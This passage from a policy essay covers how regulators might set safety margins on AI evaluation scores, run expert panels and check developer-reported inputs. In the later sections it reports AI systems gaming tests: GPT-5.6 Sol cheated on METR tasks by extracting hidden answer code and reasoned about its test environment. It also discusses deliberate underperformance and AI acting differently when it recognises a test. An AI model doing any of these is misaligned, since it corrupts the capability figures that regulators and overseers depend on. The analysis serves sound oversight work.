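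The resulting margins are uneven. EN 1990 lets each country use either its basic load formula or the higher result from an alternative pair of formulas. For the beam above, the alternative gives 205 kN instead of 225 kN. A beam that only just met this lower requirement would be weaker, and under the same invented assumptions about 50 in 100,000 such beams would fail instead of 7. Such estimates also depend on the statistical distributions the analyst assumes, so *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990* evaluates the reliability of different building structures under different assumptions. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* recommends slightly larger factors for wind and snow, and a smaller one for the weight of materials that vary little.

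BSI's text calls failure probabilities such as 7 in 100,000 "notional" and uses them to compare designs. No one claims that beams actually fail at that rate. The JCSS model code treats these probabilities as degrees of belief, which at best estimate real frequencies and may be too high or too low.

### What the second generation changes

The second generation of Eurocodes is due to replace the first in 2027, according to *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025), workshop slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). In the UK, the old standards remain in force until BSI withdraws them on 30 March 2028.

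The 2020 draft keeps the beam check and the target of 3.8 for ordinary buildings, and it makes partial factors the default method. The main change for code writers is a step-by-step calibration procedure. JRC's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024) collects the probability models for loads and materials that this procedure requires.

It is less certain whether they will use it. *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (Slobbe, 2022) says that researchers have calibrated codes to a reliability target since the 1970s, but that the Eurocode committees for particular materials still generally don't, probably because they find the method too complex. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) says the debate over targets and load factors for the new generation of Eurocodes is still under way.

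### Fewer tests, larger margin

The part of EN 1990 that comes closest to the problem of testing AI systems concerns new products with no established factor. A manufacturer tests some samples, and the standard sets the design strength at the average result minus k standard deviations. The fewer the tests, the larger k becomes. Suppose the samples of a new steel connector hold 100 kN on average and vary by 10%:

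| Number of tests | k if the variation is unknown beforehand | Design strength | k if earlier tests established the variation | Design strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no value | none | 4.36 | 56 kN |
| 4 | 11.40 | none (the formula gives less than zero) | 3.44 | 66 kN |
| 5 | 7.85 | 22 kN | 3.37 | 66 kN |
| 10 | 4.51 | 55 kN | 3.23 | 68 kN |
| 30 | 3.44 | 66 kN | 3.13 | 69 kN |
| Unlimited | 3.04 | 70 kN | 3.04 | 70 kN |

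Four tests of a familiar kind of product justify the same design strength as 30 tests of an unfamiliar one. A manufacturer can still use an unfamiliar product after five tests, but is allowed to rely on less than a quarter of its average strength.

### A margin on an AI system's score

A regulator could treat incomplete testing of AI systems in the same way. For example, a hypothetical rule requires safeguards when a system can complete 30% of an official set of attack tasks from start to finish. One developer's system completes 18% in testing. Determined users may get more out of the system than the testers did, so the developer multiplies this score by an official factor that depends on how thorough the testing was.

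| Testing before release (invented) | Official factor (invented) | Adjusted score | Safeguards compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts spent three months trying to raise the score | 1.2 | 21.6% | No |
| The developer's own staff spent three months | 1.5 | 27% | No |
| The developer's own staff spent two weeks | 2.0 | 36% | Yes |

The developer needs to do only one multiplication, which an inspector can check in a minute. The developer in the bottom row could also commission more thorough testing to qualify for a lower factor, though the new testers might find a higher score. Under EN 1990, stricter inspection can similarly justify a smaller factor on strength.

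Multiplying a score of zero adds no margin. If a system fails all 20 tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The regulator could require developers to multiply that upper limit instead, much as engineers start from a low estimate of strength rather than the average. With a factor of 2, the adjusted score would be 28%, just below the trigger.

To calibrate the factor, the regulator could compare each earlier AI system's score before release with the best score anyone later got from it. Suppose that in five suitable systems the later score averaged 1.4 times the earlier one, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the regulator knew that these figures held for all AI systems, a factor of 1.9 would cover 95% of them, and a factor of 2.3 would match the caution that EN 1990 applies to strength. With only five cases and no earlier knowledge of the variation,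 EN 1990's multiplier on the standard deviation, k, is 7.85, which gives a factor of 1.4 + 7.85 × 0.3 = 3.76.

The developer's 18% would become 34%, 41% or 68%. Any of the three would make safeguards compulsory, but a system that scored 10% would require them only with the largest factor. The increase from 2.3 to 3.76 is due entirely to the regulator's limited knowledge.

### Where the analogy breaks down

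Even 3.76 is valid only if the next AI system resembles the five earlier ones. EN 1990 permits these statistics only for samples from a sufficiently uniform population. For calibration, the CEN draft calls for structures of the same material with similar uses, layouts and dominant kinds of load. AI developers change their training methods and tools from one system to the next, so a regulator could seldom show that its cases meet a comparable standard. An AI system, unlike a beam in a laboratory, may also perform differently when it recognises a test.

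Engineers can also learn from collapses. If a million beams each had a 7-in-100,000 chance of failing over 50 years, about 70 would fail. If the true rate were ten times higher, about 700 would fail, and investigators would probably notice. Among 20 AI systems with the same chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.0014, or 0.014 if the regulator's estimate were ten times too low. In either case, there would most likely be no catastrophes to learn from. A few years without a catastrophe are also a poor substitute for a building tradition, because they tell us little about more capable systems.

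Another difficulty is that the formula for β treats load and strength as independent. That is reasonable for snow, which falls on strong and weak roofs alike, but not for attackers, who look for weak points. If a developer's safeguards had 100 separate routes around them, each with a 7-in-100,000 chance of being open, attackers who could try them all would have a 0.7% chance of finding a way through, 100 times the chance for a single route.

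Building codes also leave gross human error out of the calculation, although it strongly affects how often structures fail, and address it with checks instead. EN 1990 recommends that a separate organisation review the design of a concert hall, but it lets the designer of a greenhouse check their own work. Vrouwenvelder (2014) notes that probability methods should in principle cover every uncertainty, but that engineers still rely on quality assurance and on structures that can survive local damage. Similarly, a larger safety factor on a test score would not have revealed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for eleven months.

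The new edition's draft recommends partial factors for usual situations and suggests a full analysis of risks and costs where both the uncertainties and the consequences are outside the common range. Both are outside that range for catastrophic misuse of AI. But a full analysis would need the kind of estimates of attack rates and death tolls that supporters of simple triggers distrust.

An AI regulator can still adopt the division of work, in which specialists do the statistics once and everyone else multiplies by the resulting factor, and the principle that less testing calls for a larger margin. It cannot use the evidence that justifies 1.35 or 1.5, because that came from generations of similar buildings. Its own factor would be a policy choice, like the toxicologists' 100, and it would be better to present it that way than to attach a failure probability that nobody could defend.

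## Can experts turn evaluation scores into official uplift and harm figures?

A regulator that has no past cases to calibrate against can ask specialists to estimate uplift and harm. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting their estimates, recording the uncertainty in each, and combining them. The nuclear industry commonly relies on it, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. SaferAI has tried it on AI-assisted cyberattacks.

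### Two ways to question a panel

SaferAI used the IDEA procedure (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate). Each expert first studies a question alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts then see each other's answers and discuss them to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. Afterwards each expert revises their answers privately, and the organisers combine the results mathematically.

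The simplest way to combine experts' estimates is to count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical method instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the expert judges their own uncertainty well, then out of every 20 true answers, about one should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

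The calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit this pattern:

calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in band i, and pᵢ is the expected share (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05). χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the organisers can exclude anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff.

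In an invented example, three experts answer 20 test questions:

| | True answers in the four bands | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Expert B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 20% |
| Expert C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but half of the true answers fell outside them, so C gets almost no weight.

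The organisers then ask how much an AI system would raise amateurs' chance of making and releasing a virus. A's mean estimate is 0.2 percentage points, B's is 0.5 and C's is 3.2. (The full method combines the experts' whole probability distributions, but the mean of the combined distribution is the weighted average of their means.) With ten groups and 100,000 deaths per success, as in the earlier invented case, equal weights give an uplift of 1.3 points and 13,000 added deaths a year, while Cooke's weights, applied to the same estimates, give 0.26 points and 2,600 deaths. Under the earlier invented limits, the developer would have to withhold its system if the estimates were weighted equally, but could release it with filters if Cooke's weights were used.

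### From hacking puzzles to malware

SaferAI's first attempt covered one step of one attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes criminals who have tricked their way into a large American company and must now create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the criminals' chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts estimated how this would change if the criminals had full access to an AI system of a given ability.

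The researchers described that ability with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle's first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed, is a rough measure of its difficulty. They picked five puzzles with first solve times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts to estimate the criminals' chance of success if it was the hardest puzzle the AI system could solve. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle to read about it, make an estimate, discuss it and revise.

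The experts' estimates implied a 30–35% chance of success for the AI systems of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and a 40–65% chance for a system that could solve Cybench's hardest puzzles.

Few people stand behind these figures. Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, nine took part and seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two who had misunderstood the question, which left five complete sets of answers. The experts worked in two separate groups. This is how they answered for a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team about four hours:

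| | Estimates before discussion | Estimates after discussion | Average after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% | 58% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% | 33% |

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together, but it widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI system that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware work is much messier than an isolated puzzle. The five final answers average 48%, a figure that none of the experts believed. A regulator would put the uplift at 33 points if it questioned only Group A, and at eight points if it questioned only Group B.

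The experts disagreed partly because the question was unclear. They asked how well the company defends itself and how long the criminals have, and they differed on whether "can solve" meant once or reliably. A regulator could fix this with a more precise scenario and more time. But Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind wouldn't settle the main dispute over what can be inferred from them about real attacks. They recommend tests that more closely resemble the real task, such as uplift studies.

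### Fifty estimates for one scenario

In December 2025, SaferAI and its co-authors published a much larger exercise, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It followed six steps:

1. Choose the threat scenarios.
2. Break each one down into attackers, attempts, steps of the attack and damage.
3. Estimate the baseline value of each quantity.
4. Choose tests of AI systems whose results bear on those quantities.
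5. Ask experts how each quantity would change as the test results improve.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that gives a range for yearly damage.

For the fourth step, the researchers considered 24 sets of cyber tests and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither set tests whether an AI system can deceive people, but the largest increase in risk for the AI systems of the time was in a phishing scenario, in which criminals trick people with fake messages.

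The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the fifth step, and nine agreed. All nine worked on the same scenario, in which criminals hold a small company's data for ransom. For each estimate, they assumed that an AI system could complete every task up to a certain difficulty, then estimated one quantity, such as the number of attackers. With ten quantities and five difficulty levels, each expert had to make about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. They discussed their answers at an online workshop and then revised them, a process that can take weeks or months. At the same rate, all nine scenarios would require about 450 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds.

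The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, attempts and damage than about probabilities. Their disagreement about these quantities also grew as the AI system's assumed ability increased, while their disagreement about probabilities did not. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while damage has no upper limit. An official panel would have the most trouble producing a single number for harm and for the attack rate. A few very high estimates also pulled the average increase in risk above the middle half of the results. The researchers suggest estimating rare, very large losses separately, because people find it hard to allow for them when giving an average and a range.

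Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a value three times lower than the one for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Experts should have given wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were much better than others at recognising when they might be wrong.

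### Experts simulated by AI

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they instructed to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. They also used these simulated experts in the ransom scenario to compare them with the human panel. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human panel's estimates was sometimes more than ten times as large as the increase based on theirs. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more, perhaps only because all five were the same AI system.

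The simulated experts sometimes gave ranges that were too narrow, which partly caused an apparent fall in risk. The simulation calculates an average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose that without AI the damage from an attack is most likely $2 million, with a range from $1 million to $21 million. The average is (1 + 8 + 21) ÷ 6 = $5 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely damage with AI to $3 million but gives a range of only $2 million to $4 million, the average falls to $3 million. The researchers found such narrow ranges in the two scenarios where AI appeared to reduce the risk.

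The exercise is useful to a regulator even though the researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. It shows how much expert time an official table would take. It also gives a reason not to save that time by using simulated experts, since their low estimates of attackers and damage would lead to lighter duties.

### What biologists expected

For biological weapons, the largest survey is Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. All of them estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*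 gives the experts' medians:

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards include withholding the most capable AI systems from public download, making their filters harder to bypass, and requiring makers of custom DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts expected these measures to remove about 90% of the added risk, but nobody has tested them against real attackers.

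The survey gives a test result and the risk that goes with it, which is what an official uplift conversion needs, but it doesn't give the harm figure, which depends on how many people each epidemic kills. An increase in the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 expected deaths a year if each epidemic kills 100,000 people, and 12,000 if each kills a million.

Most participants thought AI would not match the best team on the virology test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If a regulator had adopted the survey's median as its official conversion, it would have had to raise its yearly risk estimate fivefold that month. Yet when the institute surveyed another group of experts and superforecasters after August 2025, their median for a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two results don't contradict each other, because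 the groups differed and developers had strengthened some safeguards in the meantime. But they give a regulator little reason to believe that a different panel would have produced the same conversion table.

### What a laboratory trial measured

An experiment can replace some of this guesswork. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave them access to either the internet alone or the internet plus the best AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success in three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

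| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew human cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. People with AI did get further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, they reached the stage more often than the other group did. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled the study's five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might have no effect or even lower the chance of success.

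These results were much weaker than one might expect from o3's lead over expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong, and some manual skills are hard to learn from written instructions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* treats the main result as some evidence against a large effect. It is less clear how large an effect the result rules out, because so few people finished. The 95% range for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the result is compatible with anything from AI lowering it by five percentage points to raising it by almost 11. That range just includes the ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario,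 which he estimated would add thousands of expected deaths a year. A conventional trial would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10%.

The trial ran from June to August 2025 and tested systems from that year. Participants received new systems as they came out, including GPT-5 six weeks in, and the results were published the following February. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 systems appears to have reported results. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since both AI systems and people's skill in using them will improve. The trial also gave participants a laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. An attacker would not have this help, so the participants' success rates may overstate the chance of success in a real attack, even if the measured uplift understates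 what a newer system would provide.

### Do test questions pick the right experts?

The trial also made it possible to test the experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict its results:

| Median prediction for all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
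| 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists | 20% | 40% |
| The 17 virologists alone | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, even though they knew the most about laboratory work. They may have forgotten how hard that work is for beginners, but the groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance. A regulator that filled its panel with virologists would probably have set the official uplift too high for the AI systems of 2025.

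Cooke's method would give the virologists less weight and the superforecasters more. That helps if people who predict a laboratory trial well also predict epidemics well, but nobody can check this directly because the epidemics haven't happened. Parry and colleagues did check whether the two kinds of prediction go together. They scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers and compared the best fifth with the whole group:

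| Chance in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 people | 0.3% | 0.005–1% |
| The 15 most accurate | 0.18% | 0.01–0.725% |

The most accurate people gave a somewhat lower median, but they disagreed with each other almost as much as everyone else did. Even within the middle half of their answers, the highest was more than 70 times the lowest. Selecting experts by their test results therefore did little to narrow the range a regulator would have to choose from.

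Twelve questions about closely related results are also a weaker test than twelve independent ones. So few novices succeeded that anyone who expected them to struggle would have done well on several questions at once. Cooke's calibration score assumes the questions are independent, so it would overstate the evidence of that person's forecasting skill.

The choice of test questions can reverse the ranking of experts. Experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to match the best virologists on a written test, but they overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Someone who generally doubts AI would have done badly on the first question and well on the second. A regulator that tested experts only on laboratory trials would therefore give the most weight to sceptics, who might be the last to expect the next jump in ability.

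Test questions can still reveal habits that matter for any estimate, such as giving ranges that are too narrow. They are most useful when they resemble the question the panel has to answer. An expert who has predicted ransomware losses well for several years has shown some skill relevant to predicting next year's. Nobody can build a similar record of predicting how often terrorists release engineered viruses. A regulator could therefore weight experts by their test performance when estimating common cybercrimes, and use the test only to exclude plainly overconfident experts when estimating rare catastrophes.

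After learning the trial's results and seeing each other's forecasts, 65 of the 77 answered again. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers covered a much narrower range. These changes may reflect both learning and conformity, as in SaferAI's two groups, so a regulator shouldn't take agreement as proof of accuracy.

### Rules for an official panel

SaferAI's panels consisted of whoever accepted an invitation. That is reasonable for research, but if the answers determine whether a company may release a product, someone will ask why these people were chosen. The regulator should publish the qualifications it requires and the number of seats for each field. The trial's results suggest that some seats should go to people with strong forecasting records. The regulator should also appoint the panel before it sees any developer's test results, and pay members for weeks of work. Two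 separate panels would cost more, but the difference between their estimates would show how much a figure depends on who is on the panel.

Panel members shouldn't estimate the risk from a company that employs or funds them, or in which they own shares. Specialists are so few that banning everyone with such ties could leave the panel short of knowledge. The regulator could instead let these people present evidence and answer questions without submitting estimates. The same rule would exclude simulated experts based on a developer's own AI system.

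The regulator also has to check whether its sources are independent of each other. Righetti wrote the risk estimate used earlier and co-authored both the biorisk survey and the laboratory trial. This overlap is natural in a small field and doesn't make the work wrong, but a panel that treated the three sources as separate confirmations could count some of the same judgements more than once.

Staff who are not on the panel should write the test questions and keep the answers secret. Good questions are about results that will be known within a year, such as the outcome of a trial in progress or police figures on ransom payments. The regulator needs enough questions, drawn from enough different sources, that one surprising result can't determine the ranking.

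The regulator should publish the panel's reasons, with members' names removed if necessary. Murray and colleagues published each expert's estimates and reasons together, so readers can tell that the 48% is an average of two opposing views. If a reason could help an attacker, the regulator can withhold it and state that it has done so.

The regulator must set rules for combining estimates and excluding answers before anyone submits an estimate. In the pilot, the researchers excluded two experts after the workshop for misunderstanding the question. In an official process, whoever decides on exclusions should not be able to see how they would change the result. The regulator should also decide in advance what to do if the panel splits into camps, as SaferAI's did. It could calculate the developer's duties separately from each camp's figures. The disagreement affects the decision only if those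 duties differ. In that case, officials should openly choose which error they would rather risk, because averaging the figures would hide that choice.

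## Which inputs can an outsider check?

An expert panel can estimate what a test result means for an attacker, but the result itself comes from the developer, who knows the consequences of reporting a high score. The regulator-owned design works only if outsiders can check what developers report. The same AI system can get very different scores on the same test, all of them reported honestly. This can make even test scores hard to check, though they seem like the easiest input because anyone with access can rerun the test.

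### One AI system, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, its makers published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two runs used different harnesses, the software that connects an AI system to a test. Under the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, Astra kept only the notes it chose to carry forward. The other harness used features OpenAI had built, which preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long games so that it could reuse earlier work.

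The two headline scores also came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the system works on a problem before it acts. These are four of the six settings, with the cost of each test to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
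| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

A regulator's $20,000 cap on the cost of a test would have excluded every run under the standard harness but allowed the run with the best score.

Such results are easy to mix up. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the older score came from the standard harness. TNW made the same mistake in its own coverage. Part of the apparent gain came from the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that the same kind of features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%.

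ARC Prize uses a standard harness to compare developers on equal terms, and a second harness to measure what a system can do with its developer's own features. It will publish both scores and label them. The second score matters more for a safety trigger, because paying customers get those features and some customers may be attackers. But a developer that wants a low score has little reason to offer the regulator its best set-up. A regulator could require both tests and count the higher score.

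### Three results from one set of runs

METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task that the system completes half the time. It expresses that length as the time a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the system cheated more often than any public one METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a system exploits a flaw in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depends on what the scorer does with such runs:

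| Runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, partly because long tasks are scarce. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR put at 16 hours or more, but it ranks far above if cheating counts as success.

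Someone with METR's records could reproduce all three figures, so repeating the calculation would not settle which one to use. That choice depends on the threat scenario. A run with cheating is a failure if the trigger concerns the ability to do long software projects unaided, but it may be evidence of the ability that worries the regulator if the trigger concerns breaking into computers. The public body that writes the scenarios should therefore also write the scoring rule. It should specify the instructions too, because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a system cheats.

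### What the rule has to fix

Even the name of the AI system is not specific enough. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, compressed a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to fit it into secure hardware. The compressed copy answered 51.4% of a set of exam questions correctly, while a more precise copy, which could also read longer texts, got 58.9%. A rule that wants repeatable scores has to fix at least these conditions:

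| Condition | What the rule must state |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact trained system, and whether its filters and refusals are on |
| Tools | The harness, the memory features, and any access to the internet or to software for running code |
| Budget | Reasoning effort, running time and spending |
| Attempts | How many tries the system gets at each task, and whether one success is enough |
| Scoring | What counts as success, and what happens to runs with cheating |
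| Secrecy | Who may see the questions before and after the test |
| Tolerance | How far a repeat may differ from the first result, and which result then counts |

The number of attempts alone can determine the outcome. A system that solves a task in 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

The tolerance depends mainly on the number of questions. Suppose a developer and a public institute each draw n fresh questions from the same large pool, and the system answers a share p of the pool correctly. The difference between their two results has a standard deviation of

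√(2p(1 − p) / n)

For the 44% in the invented case of two developers, the difference between the results of two 100-question tests has a standard deviation of seven percentage points. Two honestly run tests would therefore differ by more than 14 points about one time in 20. Reducing that 14-point margin to five points takes about 760 questions per test. Using the same questions in both tests also reduces the difference, but more people then have to keep them secret.

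A developer could also run the test repeatedly and report only the most favorable result. With 100 fresh questions each time, the lowest of ten results would be about eight points below the average. The regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to register every run in advance and report every result. The official factor for incomplete testing, described earlier, would still apply to the reported score.

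Uplift studies with human participants are much harder to repeat. A second laboratory trial with 153 novices would take months and might still give a noticeably different result by chance. An outsider would instead have to inspect how the developer recruited people, assigned them to groups and recorded their results, and accept that nobody will repeat the measurement before a release.

### Scores that mislead every tester

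Test questions can leak into the text that developers use for training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaks in about half of 31 AI systems. Keeping the questions secret matters most for tests of safeguards, where a leak makes the system look safer because the developer may have trained it to refuse those very requests. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a leak makes the system look more dangerous, which is against the developer's interest.

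Developers are more tempted to score too low than too high on a capability test. They may test half-heartedly, or the system itself may do worse than it can. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, want the EU's capability tests to guard against companies that underperform on purpose. A public institute can help by making its own serious effort to raise the score.

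A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Repeating the test may not expose this, since the system could recognise it both times and produce two wrong scores that agree within the tolerance.

### Inputs that are not capabilities

The official calculation also needs facts about how a developer protects and releases its system. The table shows one way a rule could define five of them.

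| Input | Unit | Evidence | Who can check it | What stays a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance of safeguards to misuse | Share of secret harmful requests that get through, and share of traffic that filters cover | Test results and filter logs | Public institute for the test, auditor for the logs | Whether the testers tried as hard as attackers would |
| Security of the weights | Required controls in place, and number of people with access | Site inspections, staged break-ins and access records | Security auditor | Whether a well-funded state could still steal the system |
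| Number of users | People who send more than a set number of requests a month | Account and server records | Auditor with access to the records | How many users are dangerous |
| Access and tools granted | List of features open to each group of customers | Settings, contracts and trial accounts | Anyone with an account for public features, auditor for the rest | Which combinations add risk |
| Incidents | Incidents of a defined kind per million sessions | Incident records and staged incidents | Auditor, and sometimes victims or police | What counts as an incident, and how many nobody noticed |

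Tests of safeguards already exist. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) describes AILuminate, a test from the industry group MLCommons. It sends an AI system prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 areas, and some of the prompts are private so that developers can't prepare for all of them. Vanschoren warns that expert attackers may get around safeguards that pass a fixed test, and wants human testers to keep looking for new weaknesses.

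Testing a filter with harmful prompts can't show whether it is running on all real traffic. If a filter stops 95% of the harmful requests it checks but covers only 80% of traffic, it stops 76% of harmful requests overall, and fewer if attackers find the part it doesn't cover. Test prompts can measure the 95%, but only the logs can show the 80%. An auditor who had checked the logs could have noticed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors.

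The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone who copies them can run it without the developer's filters. There is no natural unit for measuring how secure they are. A count of controls treats a trivial control the same as a vital one, and a failed staged break-in shows only that one team couldn't get in. The input is much simpler if the developer publishes the weights. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that users can then remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the release back. The official calculation should therefore give such a system no credit for its filters.

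### Counting users

The most detailed proposal concerns the number of users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with an AI system. People who only read an article that someone wrote with AI don't count, because otherwise almost every internet user would.

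Each month, companies that offer access to an AI system would report how many of each of the following sent more than N requests: registered users, internet addresses used without registering, and customers using an API, which lets other software use the system. N should be above one, to exclude people who only tried the system once, but low enough to include casual users. The regulator would add up the reports from every company that offers the same system. Companies with few users would be exempt, but small companies with many users would still have to report. Röttger and colleagues suggest that only systems with millions of users should count as having high reach.

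Some double counting is unavoidable, for example when a person uses the same system through two companies. Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible. A more serious problem is that one API customer may run an app with a million users of its own, so the app's operator would have to report too.

Outsiders can't reconstruct these numbers. Downloads, search volumes and news coverage only measure popularity, and survey respondents often don't know which version they used. The regulator therefore has to rely on company reports, which an auditor could compare with server logs and bills.

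However, Röttger and colleagues designed their measure for a different kind of danger, such as political bias that gradually influences millions of people. They don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. For biological weapons, a system with ten million ordinary users may be less dangerous than one with a thousand unvetted users. The official calculation would need to account for who can get access as well as how many people do.

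### Tools and incidents

Access also includes the tools the system may use. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, Astra built its own software for each game, including maze solvers and programs that predicted how opponents would move. A developer can change a system's abilities without changing its weights by adding such a feature after release. An inspector can find public features by opening an ordinary account, but needs to see contracts and settings to find out what large customers get.

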